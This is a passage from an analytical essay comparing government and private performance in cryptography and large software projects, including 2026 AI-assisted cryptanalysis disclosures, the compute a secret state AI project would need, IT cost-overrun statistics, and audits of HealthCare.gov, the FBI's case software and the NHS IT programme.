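The tables had no special protection against another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published in 1993. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA was unaware of this attack or knew about it and left DES exposed. The agency's next visible lead was much shorter. In 1993 it published a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, and in 1995 it corrected the method without describing the flaw. French researchers published an attack on the original version in 1998. By then cryptography had become a large academic field with commercial customers.

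### Software for bombers, the Moon and the Shuttle

SAGE, the US Air Force's air-defence system of the 1950s, combined radar reports from across North America and helped operators direct fighters towards Soviet bombers. Nobody had written a program that large before. RAND, a research organization funded mainly by the Air Force, had to train many of the programmers, and in 1957 it turned that part of its work into a separate non-profit company, the System Development Corporation.

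The Apollo guidance computer steered spacecraft to the Moon with a permanent memory of about 36,000 words, each 16 bits long. Workers wove the program into the memory with copper wire, so late corrections were slow. During the first landing, in July 1969, a radar overloaded the computer with useless work. The software dropped its less important jobs, kept guiding the landing and warned the crew with an alarm.

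| System | Who wrote the software | Size | Cost or effort | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, RAND and the System Development Corporation | About 100,000 instructions in the main program | $8 billion to $12 billion for the whole system, in 1964 dollars | In use from 1958 to 1983 |
| Apollo guidance | MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory | About 36,000 words in each of two spacecraft | About 1,400 person-years | Six landings, and no mission lost to a software error |
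| Space Shuttle | IBM's federal division, which later changed owners | About 420,000 lines | $35 million a year in the mid-1990s | One known error in each of three successive versions |

The Shuttle figures come from the journalist Charles Fishman, who visited the 260-person software group in 1996 for the magazine Fast Company. He reported that a commercial program of similar complexity would have about 5,000 errors, or about 12 per thousand lines, compared with one in 420,000 lines for the Shuttle. The comparison is rough because people search some programs for errors more thoroughly than others, but that alone cannot explain such a large difference.

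The group achieved this by writing down nearly everything before it wrote any code. When NASA wanted the Shuttle to navigate by satellite, the change affected 6,366 lines, and its specification ran to 2,500 pages. Whenever someone found an error, the group also asked what in its working methods had let it through, then looked for other errors of the same kind. The software cost $35 million a year, or about $83 per line. Few companies would pay that much, since their customers tolerate occasional crashes.

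None of these projects went smoothly. In 1966 the Apollo software was late and too big for the computer's memory. The Shuttle's software cost about ten times NASA's first estimate, and in April 1981 a timing fault between the Shuttle's computers delayed the first launch by two days. SAGE worked, but by the time the Air Force finished it, the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

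Universities and contractors wrote nearly all of this code, while the government set the goal, paid, and decided whether the result was good enough. All three systems would count as government-led under the two-part standard. They are thus evidence that a state can direct a software project, but not that it can hire the programmers itself. The intelligence agencies are a better example of a state doing its own hiring.

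### What the successes had in common

One possible explanation is a fixed goal. Apollo's programmers knew where the Moon would be and could use simulators to check whether a landing program worked. Strategic Computing also had goals and deadlines, but Apollo's goal was precise enough to test. GCHQ's goal was testable too, since anyone could check that Cocks's method returned the original message. A state that wanted AGI would find such tests for mathematics and programming, but would struggle to find them for good judgement. It also could not write 2,500 pages on how a language model should change, because nobody writes the model line by line.

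Nearly all these projects had technical leadership on the government's side. When the Apollo software fell behind, Bill Tindall, a NASA engineer, took charge and made the MIT team remove features that would not fit. The NSA could judge IBM's cipher because it had its own cryptographers. The Air Force lacked such experts for SAGE, so it relied on Lincoln Laboratory, which had no computers to sell, to check the contractors' work. IBM's federal division wrote the Shuttle code, but it also worked on a civilian air-traffic control project that the US government largely abandoned in 1994. Evidently, a good contractor also needed a customer that could control its own requirements.

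Large budgets explain less of the governments' lead. Apollo spent 1,400 person-years on two programs totaling about 74,000 words of code, or some 53 words per person per year, and no company could have sold software at a price that covered that much labor. But Ellis, Cocks and Williamson needed only salaries and paper, and the abandoned air-traffic system had plenty of money. Generous budgets paid for testing and second attempts on projects whose teams already knew what they were trying to build.

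The lack of a commercial market best explains why governments were ahead in both fields, and their lead shrank once customers appeared. In 1961 only governments wanted to pay for a Moon landing, and in 1970 few private customers needed strong encryption. When banks began to need it, IBM discovered for itself something the NSA was keeping secret. IBM also used what it had learned from SAGE to build a reservation system for American Airlines, and companies were soon writing large programs without the military.

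AI has had customers for years. A government that took over an AI project could still supply money and, if it hired well, technical leadership, but unlike NASA and GCHQ, it would have commercial competitors.

### The discoveries of 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gave early evidence that AI was becoming good at codebreaking. Anthropic's researchers used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

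VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google also told the NSA privately that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* describes the weaknesses as previously unknown. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new and valid,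 according to Martin's (2026) *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC had heard about it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He said in CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that the finding, even if unexpected, was broadly among the scenarios his agency had considered.

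On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They named no algorithms. A weakness of this kind means that an attack needs fewer resources than people had believed, but it may still need more than anyone now has.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Some officials feared that China would steal the work. The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei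 adds that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, in what resembles a secret system of regulation. Even so, a request that a company can refuse does not give the government authority to decide when development stops.

The old pattern has at least partly reversed. In the 1970s academics unknowingly repeated GCHQ's work. In 2026 two companies used AI to make important discoveries about codes without the agencies' help, and then told the agencies about them. Diffie and Hellman spent years thinking about keys, whereas AI companies can apply one model to cryptography, biology and software at the same time.

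It is less clear whether the NSA was behind. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used form of public-key encryption, and that the agency had known about it for over a decade. In 2015 the NSA removed 256-bit elliptic curves from its list of methods for secret data, but kept larger ones and readmitted the older RSA. It also told suppliers who had not yet switched to elliptic curves not to spend much on the switch. The NSA cited progress in quantum computing as its reason, which Wang finds odd because quantum computers would break RSA too.

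The NSA's explanation is stronger than that suggests. It made sense to let suppliers keep RSA for a while, because those who were going to need post-quantum methods anyway would have wasted money by switching twice. This explains most of the advice, though it less clearly explains the removal of the smaller curves. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery was new also counts against the theory. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which kept Cocks's note secret for 24 years, and the NSA might not have told even a close partner what it knew.

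The reported request for a pause is consistent with both accounts. The NSA would want the companies to stop so that China did not learn about the weakness, whether the agency was surprised by the weakness or had been using it for years.

### Could a state be hiding an advanced AI project?

Cocks's discovery fitted on a few sheets of paper, whereas a frontier AI model needs a data centre. The number of chips for a training run is roughly

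chips = *C* / (*s* × *t*),

where *C* is the total number of operations, *s* is the number of useful operations that each chip performs per second, and *t* is the time in seconds. Take 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the outside estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and a training run of 100 days. An Nvidia H100 chip, running at about 40 percent of its top speed, performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The run then needs about 145,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost more than $4 billion, and with cooling and other equipment they would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as 170,000 American homes.

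The US government could probably hide the purchase. It spends more than $70 billion a year on its main intelligence programme without publishing most of the details, and it could buy through a cloud company that already orders many chips. Nvidia and the cloud company would also have to keep the secret, as IBM did with differential cryptanalysis. Most other governments would find such a purchase harder to hide, because they depend on foreign chips and the United States restricts many of those sales.

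Electricity use is better evidence of a large project than of a single training run. The NSA's data centre in Utah reportedly has a supply of 65 megawatts, enough for about 46,000 of these chips. If the agency used the whole building for AI, it could perform around 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, about a third of the estimate for Grok 4, and outsiders would see little change. But to keep up with the leading companies, it would also have to run experiments, train successive models and operate many copies of each. That would require new sites. Their substations and cooling equipment would be visible in satellite photographs, and the local utility would have to know how much power they needed. The state could still disguise such a site as a company's data centre.

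A rival project would also need several hundred people who know how to train very large models. Most of them work for a few companies, and their former colleagues would notice if dozens disappeared into government jobs. The NSA could reassign some of its own mathematicians, but they would have less practice. Such departures will become a less useful clue as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people.

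Publications have already lost much of their value as a clue to secret government work. The silence that Flyorov noticed was informative because nuclear physicists normally published. The leading American AI companies now keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a researcher who stops publishing may have joined one of them.

The NSA's behaviour suggests that it has no better model than companies do. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that in August 2026 Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said it wanted "access to all the models" on the market. The agency would want to test companies' models even if it had a better one, because adversaries might use them. But Kosiba also wanted to buy and use commercial AI faster, which would make less sense if the agency were already ahead.

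In January 2014 the Washington Post reported that the NSA was trying to build a quantum computer as part of a $79.7 million research programme. The report was based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The NSA had kept the details secret, but nothing in the documents suggested that it was ahead of public laboratories.

A secret government lead is most plausible if it comes from a new idea. If a government mathematician found a way to train models with a hundredth of the computing power, the run above would need only 1,450 chips and 2 megawatts. Several agencies could hide that in an existing building, and the few people involved could keep it secret, as Cocks and his colleagues did. But thousands of researchers at private companies are looking for similar methods, and they have far more chips to test their ideas on. By contrast, almost nobody outside the intelligence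 agencies was working on Ellis's problem in 1973.

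## What project statistics show about public and private software

Most government software does administrative work, such as paying benefits, collecting taxes and keeping personnel records, and it has a poor reputation. Researchers have compared budgets and final costs for thousands of information technology (IT) projects in government and business. Their figures suggest that a typical public project keeps to its budget about as well as a typical private one, but that very large overruns are more common in government. It is hard to tell how much more common, because most companies choose not to share their records.

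### How one disaster changes the average

Suppose an agency runs ten software projects, each with a budget of $10 million. Three cost $9 million, three cost $10 million, three cost $11 million and the tenth costs $50 million. The agency has spent $140 million instead of $100 million, a mean overrun of 40 percent. But its median overrun, the middle value when the projects are ranked by cost, is zero. The mean is useful to a treasury that pays all the bills, and the median to a manager who wants to know what usually happens. The public mostly hears about the tenth project, so that project shapes the agency's reputation.

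The gap between the average and the median can be even larger in real organizations. In a review of earlier research, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (*Double Whammy*, 2013) mention an organization whose 867 projects ran over budget by 286 percent on average, although the median project cost 38 percent less than planned.

A distribution is fat-tailed if extreme cases are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Adult height has thin tails, since nobody is five times as tall as the average person. IT costs have a very fat tail, as *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) showed using data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half the projects came from 872 companies and the rest from 104 US government agencies. The data included both an estimated and a final cost for 4,677 projects.

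About one project in ten cost more than twice its estimate. Among these, the overruns followed a power law. If *x* is a project's final cost divided by its estimate, the share of these projects that exceed *x* is about

(2 / *x*)^1.3.

The formula implies that, of the projects that exceed twice their estimates, about 41 percent also exceed four times, 12 percent exceed ten times and 5 percent exceed twenty times. Even this is too optimistic, because the data contain more extreme overruns than the formula predicts.

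With a tail like this, an organization that runs more projects should expect its worst overrun to be larger. Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculate that the largest expected overrun grows with the number of projects raised to the power of 0.77. A government with ten times as many projects as a company should therefore expect its worst overrun to be about six times as large, even if its managers are just as good.

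They attribute the fat tail to dependencies between the parts of an IT system, which let trouble in one part spread to others. They simulated a system of 300 parts in which half had no dependents and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a random part went over budget and passed its whole overrun on to the parts that depended on it. The total costs had a power-law tail, but it began at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data. The simulation shows that chain reactions can produce a fat tail, but it is weak evidence that they caused the one in the real data.

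Software projects are unusually risky, whoever pays for them. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 types of project and finds that cost overruns have the fattest tail in IT. It estimates that this tail is fat enough to make the mean infinite in theory. The average overrun may therefore never stabilize as researchers add more projects, so a comparison of two sectors' averages can depend heavily on a few extreme cases.

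### Public and private projects side by side

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, studied 1,471 projects and found an average overrun of 27 percent. One in six was a disaster, with an average overrun of 200 percent. They reported "little difference" between public agencies and the other organizations in the sample, but public agencies ran 92 percent of the projects, leaving only about 120 private projects for comparison.

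The sample had other weaknesses. Of about 200 private organizations asked for data, 20 took part. Another 149 projects came from auditors' reports, and auditors tend to look at projects in trouble. Most of the rest came from US budget forms, and the researchers counted a project as finished once it had spent 90 percent of its budget, so they could have missed late overruns.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), published a year later, reports results for 1,355 large public projects. The sample included no private projects, so it could not show which sector did better. The median project kept to its budget and took 24 percent longer than planned. But 18 percent of the projects went more than 25 percent over budget, and their typical overrun was 130 percent.

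The median may make governments look better than they are, because a project that loses its funding can appear to have saved money. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that half of public IT projects had their budgets cut in the previous four years, by an average of 75 percent. In *Double Whammy*, however, they put the share of projects with political budget cuts at only 6 percent, so neither number is very reliable.

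The 2022 study has a much better private sample, with 1,748 projects. The newest direct comparison is *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, which McKinsey wrote with Oxford Global Projects after the Covid pandemic. It covers more than 6,000 projects completed between 2001 and 2017.

| Measure | Source | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median final cost, as a multiple of the estimate | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 0.9 | 1.0 |
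| Mean final cost, as a multiple of the estimate | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Projects over budget | McKinsey | About 1 in 3 | Nearly 1 in 2 |
| Projects at least 100% over budget | McKinsey | 7% | 14% |
| Projects 400% over budget | McKinsey | 1% | 4% |
| Projects that finished late | McKinsey | Just over half | More than 80% |
| Average duration | McKinsey | 2.4 years | 3.9 years |

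The medians are close but the means are far apart, as in the example of the ten projects. A single project can also change the means a lot. The worst overrun in the 2022 study was a private project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Without it, the private mean would fall from 1.4 to about 1.2, and governments would look even worse by comparison. Yet when Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the shape of the tail in the federal data and the companies' data, they found no statistically significant difference.

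McKinsey puts the average public overrun at nearly three times the private one. The 2022 study implies almost the same ratio, with overruns of 110 percent for public projects and 40 percent for private ones. This agreement is weak evidence because McKinsey's database grew out of its earlier work with the Oxford researchers and probably contains many of the same projects. McKinsey also sells advice to governments on running such projects. Its finding that disasters are about twice as common among public projects is still the best available estimate, but it comes from a single group of related datasets.

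Figures from other sources can make the public and private sectors look alike. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite official data showing that only 35 percent of the US Defense Department's IT projects were within budget in the 2020 financial year. *Double Whammy* cites a survey in which finance chiefs said that only 35 percent of their departments' IT projects came in on budget. Overspending is clearly common in both sectors, although the exact match is a coincidence.

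### The claim that 13 percent of large government projects succeed

A much more pessimistic figure has circulated among American officials for years. The *De-risking Guide* from 18F, a technology consultancy inside the US government, stated that only 13 percent of large government software projects succeed. Nextgov's *18F Says 6 Core Concepts Can Reduce Risk in Federal Tech Projects* (2020) repeated the number. In *Reducing IT Project Risk*, Jaquith (2025) gave Michigan legislators a similar success rate of 11 percent for government contracts over $6 million.

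Both figures come from the Standish Group, a research firm that has published success rates for software projects since 1994. According to a footnote in the 18F guide, the 13 percent figure covers projects worth at least $6 million in Europe and the United States. The footnote does not specify that they were all government projects, and they were certainly not all federal. A later version of the guide cites a 2015 Standish report.

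That same year, Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015* gave a success rate of 11 percent for large projects across all industries. If the 13 percent figure for large government projects is right, they did no worse than large projects in general, though Standish's "large" category may not match the $6 million threshold.

Across projects of all sizes, government had the lowest success rate of any named industry in the Standish report, at 21 percent, compared with 24 percent for telecoms, 30 percent for banking and 35 percent for retail. But Standish calls industry a minor factor. Project size made a much bigger difference, and small projects succeeded 61 percent of the time.

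A difference in project size alone could produce the whole gap in success rates between governments and banks. Suppose both succeed with 61 percent of small projects and 11 percent of large ones. If 38 percent of a bank's projects are small, its overall success rate is 30 percent. If only 20 percent of a government's projects are small, its rate is 21 percent. These shares are invented, but they show why we cannot judge from the overall rates which sector is more competent.

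Standish's definition of success is also a problem. For years, Standish counted a project as a success if it finished on time and on budget with all the features in the original plan. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, argued that this mainly measures forecast accuracy and rewards bad forecasts. They tested the definition on 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects. Eveleens (2009) described three of the organizations involved in a talk with the same title.

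| How the organization made forecasts | Projects | Typical forecasting error | "Success" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added large safety margins to its budgets | 867 | 233% | 67% |
| Forecast costs fairly accurately | 140 | 12% | 59% |
| Gave optimistic forecasts of how long projects would take | 121 | 21% | 5.8% |

The organization with by far the worst forecasts got the best score, because a project can hardly exceed a hugely inflated budget. An accurate forecaster's estimates are slightly too low about half the time, and each of those projects misses the target. The accurate organization's rate fell to 35 percent once Eveleens also counted missing features.

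This matters for governments because an agency often has to persuade a legislature to pay for a project, so it has a reason to promise a low price and an early finish. An agency that did so would score badly, like the third organization, even if its engineers were as good as anyone's. Companies have internal politics too, so the bias could make either governments or companies look worse.

In 2015 Standish stopped requiring a successful project to have all its planned features and instead required satisfied customers. This answered the objection that the old definition ignored users, and it lowered the overall success rate for that year from 36 to 29 percent. But a project still had to meet its original estimates of time and cost. When the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's let people in the industry judge success by their own criteria, companies did only slightly better than government agencies,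 and traditionally managed projects had a success rate of about 63 percent.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Public projects are larger and longer than private ones. In the 2022 study, the median estimated cost was $1.7 million for public projects and $0.4 million for private ones. Length seems to explain little of the difference in overruns. *Overspend?* estimates that each extra year adds 4.2 percentage points to a public project's average cost risk. The extra year and a half that public projects take would add about 6 points, but the gap between the sectors in the 2022 study is about 70 points. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found equally fat tails among small, medium and large projects. Size may make governments miss more targets, as Standish found, but it may not explain why their average overrun is so much higher.

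Governments also have less choice about what to build. A company can turn away customers who are expensive to serve, but a benefits agency must pay everyone who is entitled, including people with no bank account or an unusual work history. A British benefits-card project that failed in 1999 was meant to serve 17 million people through 20,000 post offices. Government software also has to follow the law, which can change after an election, and often has to exchange data with much older systems. McKinsey lists old systems and changing policy goals among the reasons for overruns on public projects, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

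The strongest reason to doubt the gap is that the two sectors report their results differently. US agencies must send budget forms to the White House, and researchers can demand them under freedom of information law. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had to ask companies to volunteer their data, and only 29 of the 367 they contacted agreed. The researchers suspect that companies willing to share their data manage projects better than those that refuse, so the private figures probably make companies look better than they are.

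Both sectors' figures also leave out cancelled projects, and this could improve companies' figures more than public bodies'. McKinsey finds that most companies have procedures for stopping a failing project, while many public bodies have no clear rules for doing so. Suppose a company has the same ten projects as the agency in the earlier example, but abandons the tenth after spending $20 million on it. The cancelled project drops out of the data, so the company's mean overrun is zero even though it lost $20 million. The agency finishes its tenth project and reports a mean overrun of 40 percent. Stopping was probably the better decision, since it saved $30 million, but the statistics exaggerate the company's advantage.

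Steria, an IT services company, claimed in a study that failures of public projects were much more likely to come to light because public bodies have to account for their spending. *Public sector takes lead on IT projects* reports that the study found 53 percent of public organizations formally measured whether projects succeeded, compared with 32 percent of private ones. Steria had a commercial interest in pleasing both kinds of customer, but the claim is plausible. A company that publishes its accounts can usually keep small failures to itself, but it may have to reveal one large enough to affect those accounts, as Levi Strauss did when a project with a budget of under $5 million led to a $192.5 million charge.

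Some of the gap is probably real, though. In McKinsey's data, public projects were twice as likely as private ones to cost at least double their budgets, and hidden private failures would have to be very common to cancel out that difference. McKinsey also blames slow decisions and difficulty in hiring, which are familiar complaints about governments.

### Delivery is different from invention

These studies measure whether organizations deliver software on budget and on schedule, not their ability to invent. Most projects with a known purpose in the 2022 study were systems for managing supply chains, company resources or staff. Their buyers knew such systems could work because many other organizations already had them. Nobody has yet built AGI, so a project to build it would be closer to research.

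A project can go far over budget and still produce excellent software. The Space Shuttle's software had almost no errors, but it exceeded its first estimate by so much that it would count as a disaster in these databases. Jaquith cites a finding that 46 percent of the systems in a $35 billion sample of US military spending met their written specifications but failed to meet real needs. *Overspend?* opens with a remark by the software writer Tom DeMarco that software development "is and always will be somewhat experimental", and that finishing on time and on budget should never have been its supreme goal.

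Some causes of overruns in public software projects would matter less for AGI. A new government laboratory would not have to connect its model to a 40-year-old tax system or make it work for every citizen on the first day. It would still have to hire quickly, survive a change of government and abandon failing approaches.

The figures on delay are more relevant, because being first depends on time. If a government planned to build AGI in two years and took 24 percent longer, like the median project in *Overspend?*, it would finish almost six months late. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that the best AI models can handle would roughly triple during the delay. A government could therefore lose the lead because of an ordinary delay that would hardly matter for a payroll system.

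## What audits found in failed and rescued government IT projects

Project databases show how late and expensive each project was, but not which decisions caused the delays and costs. Auditors and inspectors general can find out more because they can demand internal emails and question the people involved. They have examined three large failures in unusual detail: a health-insurance website, a filing system for the FBI and electronic medical records for England. The US government later repaired the website, and the FBI got a working system on its second attempt. These recoveries help show what caused the failures, because the management changed while the agency and the task stayed much the same.

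### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 required a website where people could compare and choose private health insurance plans and find out whether they qualified for a subsidy. States could build their own sites, and the federal government had to build one for the 36 that did not. The job went to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health-insurance programmes. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2017) interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents to find out why the federal site failed on its first day, 1 October 2013.

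In 2010 a small team from the health department and the White House had built a simpler site under the same name. It took three months and cost about $17 million. The site showed people insurance plans but could not enrol them in one. It ran smoothly, and staff later thought this success had led them to underestimate how hard the full version would be to build.

CMS then spent much of the available time writing regulations. States kept getting more time to decide whether to join, so until early 2013 nobody knew how many people the site would have to serve. The main contractor, CGI Federal, worked in short cycles, each supposed to end with something the agency could test. But officials often changed the requirements mid-cycle, and some basic decisions about the application form came very late.

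The project had no clear leader. When the inspector general's staff asked who had led it, people named four different CMS divisions, and some named posts that had been vacant. In late 2011 the White House's chief information officer recommended appointing a chief executive. CMS gave the role to its chief operating officer in early 2013, but she already had a large job and the agency never formally announced the appointment.

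CMS spread the work over 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to beSpacific's summary of an earlier audit. It awarded 55 of them under existing agreements, which was quicker than open competition but limited the choice of bidders. Four of the 16 companies eligible to bid for the central system did so, and CMS judged only CGI Federal's proposal technically acceptable. The contract covered CGI Federal's costs and added a fixed fee, so CMS later paid the company for the hours it spent correcting its own defects.

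CMS also told CGI Federal to use an unusual database from a company called MarkLogic. CGI Federal warned that it had too few people who knew the product, and it never hired enough of them. Another contractor, QSSI, avoided the same trouble with the database because it brought in enough specialists. The lack of specialists was therefore a bigger problem than the choice of technology.

The project also needed an integrator, someone responsible for making all the parts work together. CMS thought it was doing this itself, but few of its staff had experience with a project this large. QSSI, which built the login system, did not know that every visitor would have to use it. The company expected people to browse with a separate shopping tool, but CMS postponed that tool shortly before the launch, and it would have required a login anyway.

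In some cases the site's software queried the database more than 100 times when one or two queries would have been enough. The records it retrieved were about ten times the ideal size. Together these faults could make the system move at least 500 times as much data as it needed to.

CMS received 18 written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. One consultancy's findings went to senior officials and another's went to technical staff, so neither group saw everything. Technical staff became reluctant to pass on bad news, partly because they believed they would succeed in the end. In July 2013 a fairly simple component for creating accounts turned out to have 105 defects. CMS expanded its own team from 51 people to 111, but only in August.

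On 26 September CMS discovered that the site could handle far fewer users than planned and asked a contractor to double its computing capacity in 72 hours. Nobody had tested the system from end to end. HHS OIG found no sign that CMS's leaders had seriously discussed a delay. Some staff thought the law required an October launch, but it required insurance coverage to begin by January.

On HealthCare.gov's first day, 250,000 people used the site at once, five times as many as expected. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan. A government shutdown began that same morning because Congress had not agreed on funding, and for 16 days the CMS offices working on the site had about a third of their usual staff.

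Three weeks after the launch, the government put a new manager in charge of the repair. The US chief technology officer had meanwhile recruited a small group of engineers and managers from leading technology companies. They worked beside CMS and contractor staff and assigned tasks by skill, regardless of employer. CMS made QSSI the integrator. It also bought monitoring tools; until then, the team had often learned from CNN that the site was down.

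The team decided to fix the existing code rather than start over. The site was working 42 percent of the time at the beginning of November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. The estimated value of the six main contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million.

The speed of the repair is good evidence that management had been the main problem, because most of the contractors and much of the code stayed the same. But the repair team also had more computing capacity, fewer features to deliver and the president's full attention, which may also have helped.

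### The FBI's two attempts

In 2001 the FBI still kept its official case files on paper, and its electronic index was slow and old. It started a programme called Trilogy to replace its computers, its network and its case software. The contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was to build the new case software, called the Virtual Case File. The Justice Department inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* puts Trilogy's total funding at $581.1 million. The Virtual Case File accounted for $170 million of that, according to American City and County's *Computer Woes Hinder Fbi's Work, Report Says*.

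The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the FBI's Trilogy project urgent. The FBI moved the date for its new computers and network from May 2004 to June 2003, and later to the end of 2002. It told Congress that another $70 million would speed up the work further. DOJ OIG found that Trilogy lacked a stable schedule for much of its history. Nextgov/FCW's *Virtual Case File a virtual bust* (2005) reports that the FBI also widened the software's purpose to cover closer work with intelligence agencies. Trilogy went through 15 senior technology managers, five of whom served as permanent or acting chief information officer.

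SAIC delivered a version in December 2003, and the FBI rejected it. An arbitrator later attributed 19 of 59 disputed problems to changes in the FBI's requirements and the other 40 to SAIC's mistakes. In January 2005 an FBI official said SAIC had completed only a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). By then the design was also out of date. For example, the software could not handle electronic signatures, and nobody could add them. The FBI abandoned the software a few months later.

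In March 2004, before the project failed, Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, told a congressional subcommittee that he was sceptical the FBI would have a complete system that year.

The Virtual Case File is hard to reconcile with Tomasik's argument that the government succeeds "when it really tries". After September 2001 the FBI had money, political support and an obvious national emergency to respond to. In its haste, it promised earlier dates, but it still lacked managers who could tell whether SAIC could meet them.

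In March 2006 the FBI hired Lockheed Martin to build a replacement called Sentinel. The FBI planned to spend $425 million and finish in four phases by the end of 2009. By mid-2010 it had spent $405 million and had received only two of the four phases. Outside reviewers estimated that completing the rest would take another six years and $351 million.

The FBI then took over the work. Its chief information officer, Chad Fulgham, who had managed technology on Wall Street, replaced the large contractor team with a much smaller one that reported directly to the FBI. The team worked through a list of features in two-week cycles and showed users what it had finished. It hoped to finish by September 2011, but a trial that October with several hundred users overloaded the hardware. Sentinel opened to the whole bureau in July 2012, ten months late but within its revised budget of $451 million.

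Calling the smaller team "in-house" is slightly generous, because it still included many contractors. The FBI had taken back the decisions more than the programming. It also changed its working method at the same time, so we can't tell which change helped more. The team also built on the two phases that Lockheed Martin had already delivered.

### Britain's National Programme for IT

The National Programme for IT, launched in 2002, was far larger than either American project. Its central aim was to give every National Health Service (NHS) patient in England an electronic record. Family doctors and hospitals would share a detailed record, and NHS staff across the country could see a shorter summary. According to Wired-Gov's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS*, the record systems were originally due to be in place by 2007 and to have all their functions by 2010.

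The health department divided England into five regions and contracted Accenture, BT, CSC and Fujitsu to install much the same software throughout each region. But hospitals already had their own systems and ways of working. They had little say in the choice of software and no contract with the supplier, so they had little reason to change how they worked to suit the new software.

The department paid suppliers only when they delivered working systems, the opposite of CMS's arrangement with CGI Federal. This protected taxpayers at first, but suppliers lost money when the work proved harder than expected. Accenture set aside $450 million for losses and left the programme in 2006. The department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 after the two sides failed to agree on changes, which left only BT and CSC.

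In 2008 the National Audit Office, in *The National Programme for IT in the NHS*, called the original timetable unachievable and expected the hospital systems to be four years late. It still thought the overall vision feasible, but by 2011 it no longer did. Its report that year, which had the same name, put the total budget at £11.4 billion and spending so far at £6.4 billion. The auditors did not consider the £2.7 billion spent on detailed records value for money. According to Public Finance's *Delayed NHS electronic records 'not value for money'*, they also had "no grounds for confidence" in the £4.3 billion still to be spent.

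Collins's *Summary of today's National Audit Office report on £11.4bn NHS IT scheme* noted that the health department itself agreed that "the original vision was flawed". In UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), Margaret Hodge, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, blamed the attempt to build one system for every hospital. The government announced in September 2011 that it would break up the programme.

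The programme succeeded in connecting the NHS to a fast network and giving hospitals digital X-ray images, which every hospital needed in much the same form. But its financial case remained uncertain. Wired-Gov's *Review of the final benefits statement* reports that auditors found in 2013 that around two-thirds of the estimated benefits, or £6.6 billion, were forecast for after March 2012. For three of the programmes within it, the share was 98 percent.

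### Three more failures

Similar things went wrong in air-traffic control, military logistics and payroll.

| Project | Aim | Cost and outcome | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Automation System, US Federal Aviation Administration | Replace the country's air-traffic control computers and screens | Estimate rose from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion. The agency cancelled or cut back most of it in 1994 after spending about $2.6 billion | Changing requirements, and a demand that critical functions fail for no more than about three seconds a year |
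| Expeditionary Combat Support System, US Air Force | Replace more than 200 logistics systems with one | Cancelled in 2012 after about $1 billion, with almost nothing usable | No agreement on new ways of working, and six programme managers in eight years |
| Phoenix, Canada | One pay system for about 290,000 government employees | Planned at C$310 million and launched in 2016. It paid a large share of staff wrongly, and repairs have cost billions | Managers removed functions and cancelled a pilot to stay within budget, and experienced pay staff left before the launch |

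Phoenix most closely resembles HealthCare.gov. In both cases officials could have postponed the launch and had many reasons to, but they went ahead. The Air Force, by contrast, stopped before it required anyone to use its new system, though it took about eight years to decide.

### Why the same problems keep returning

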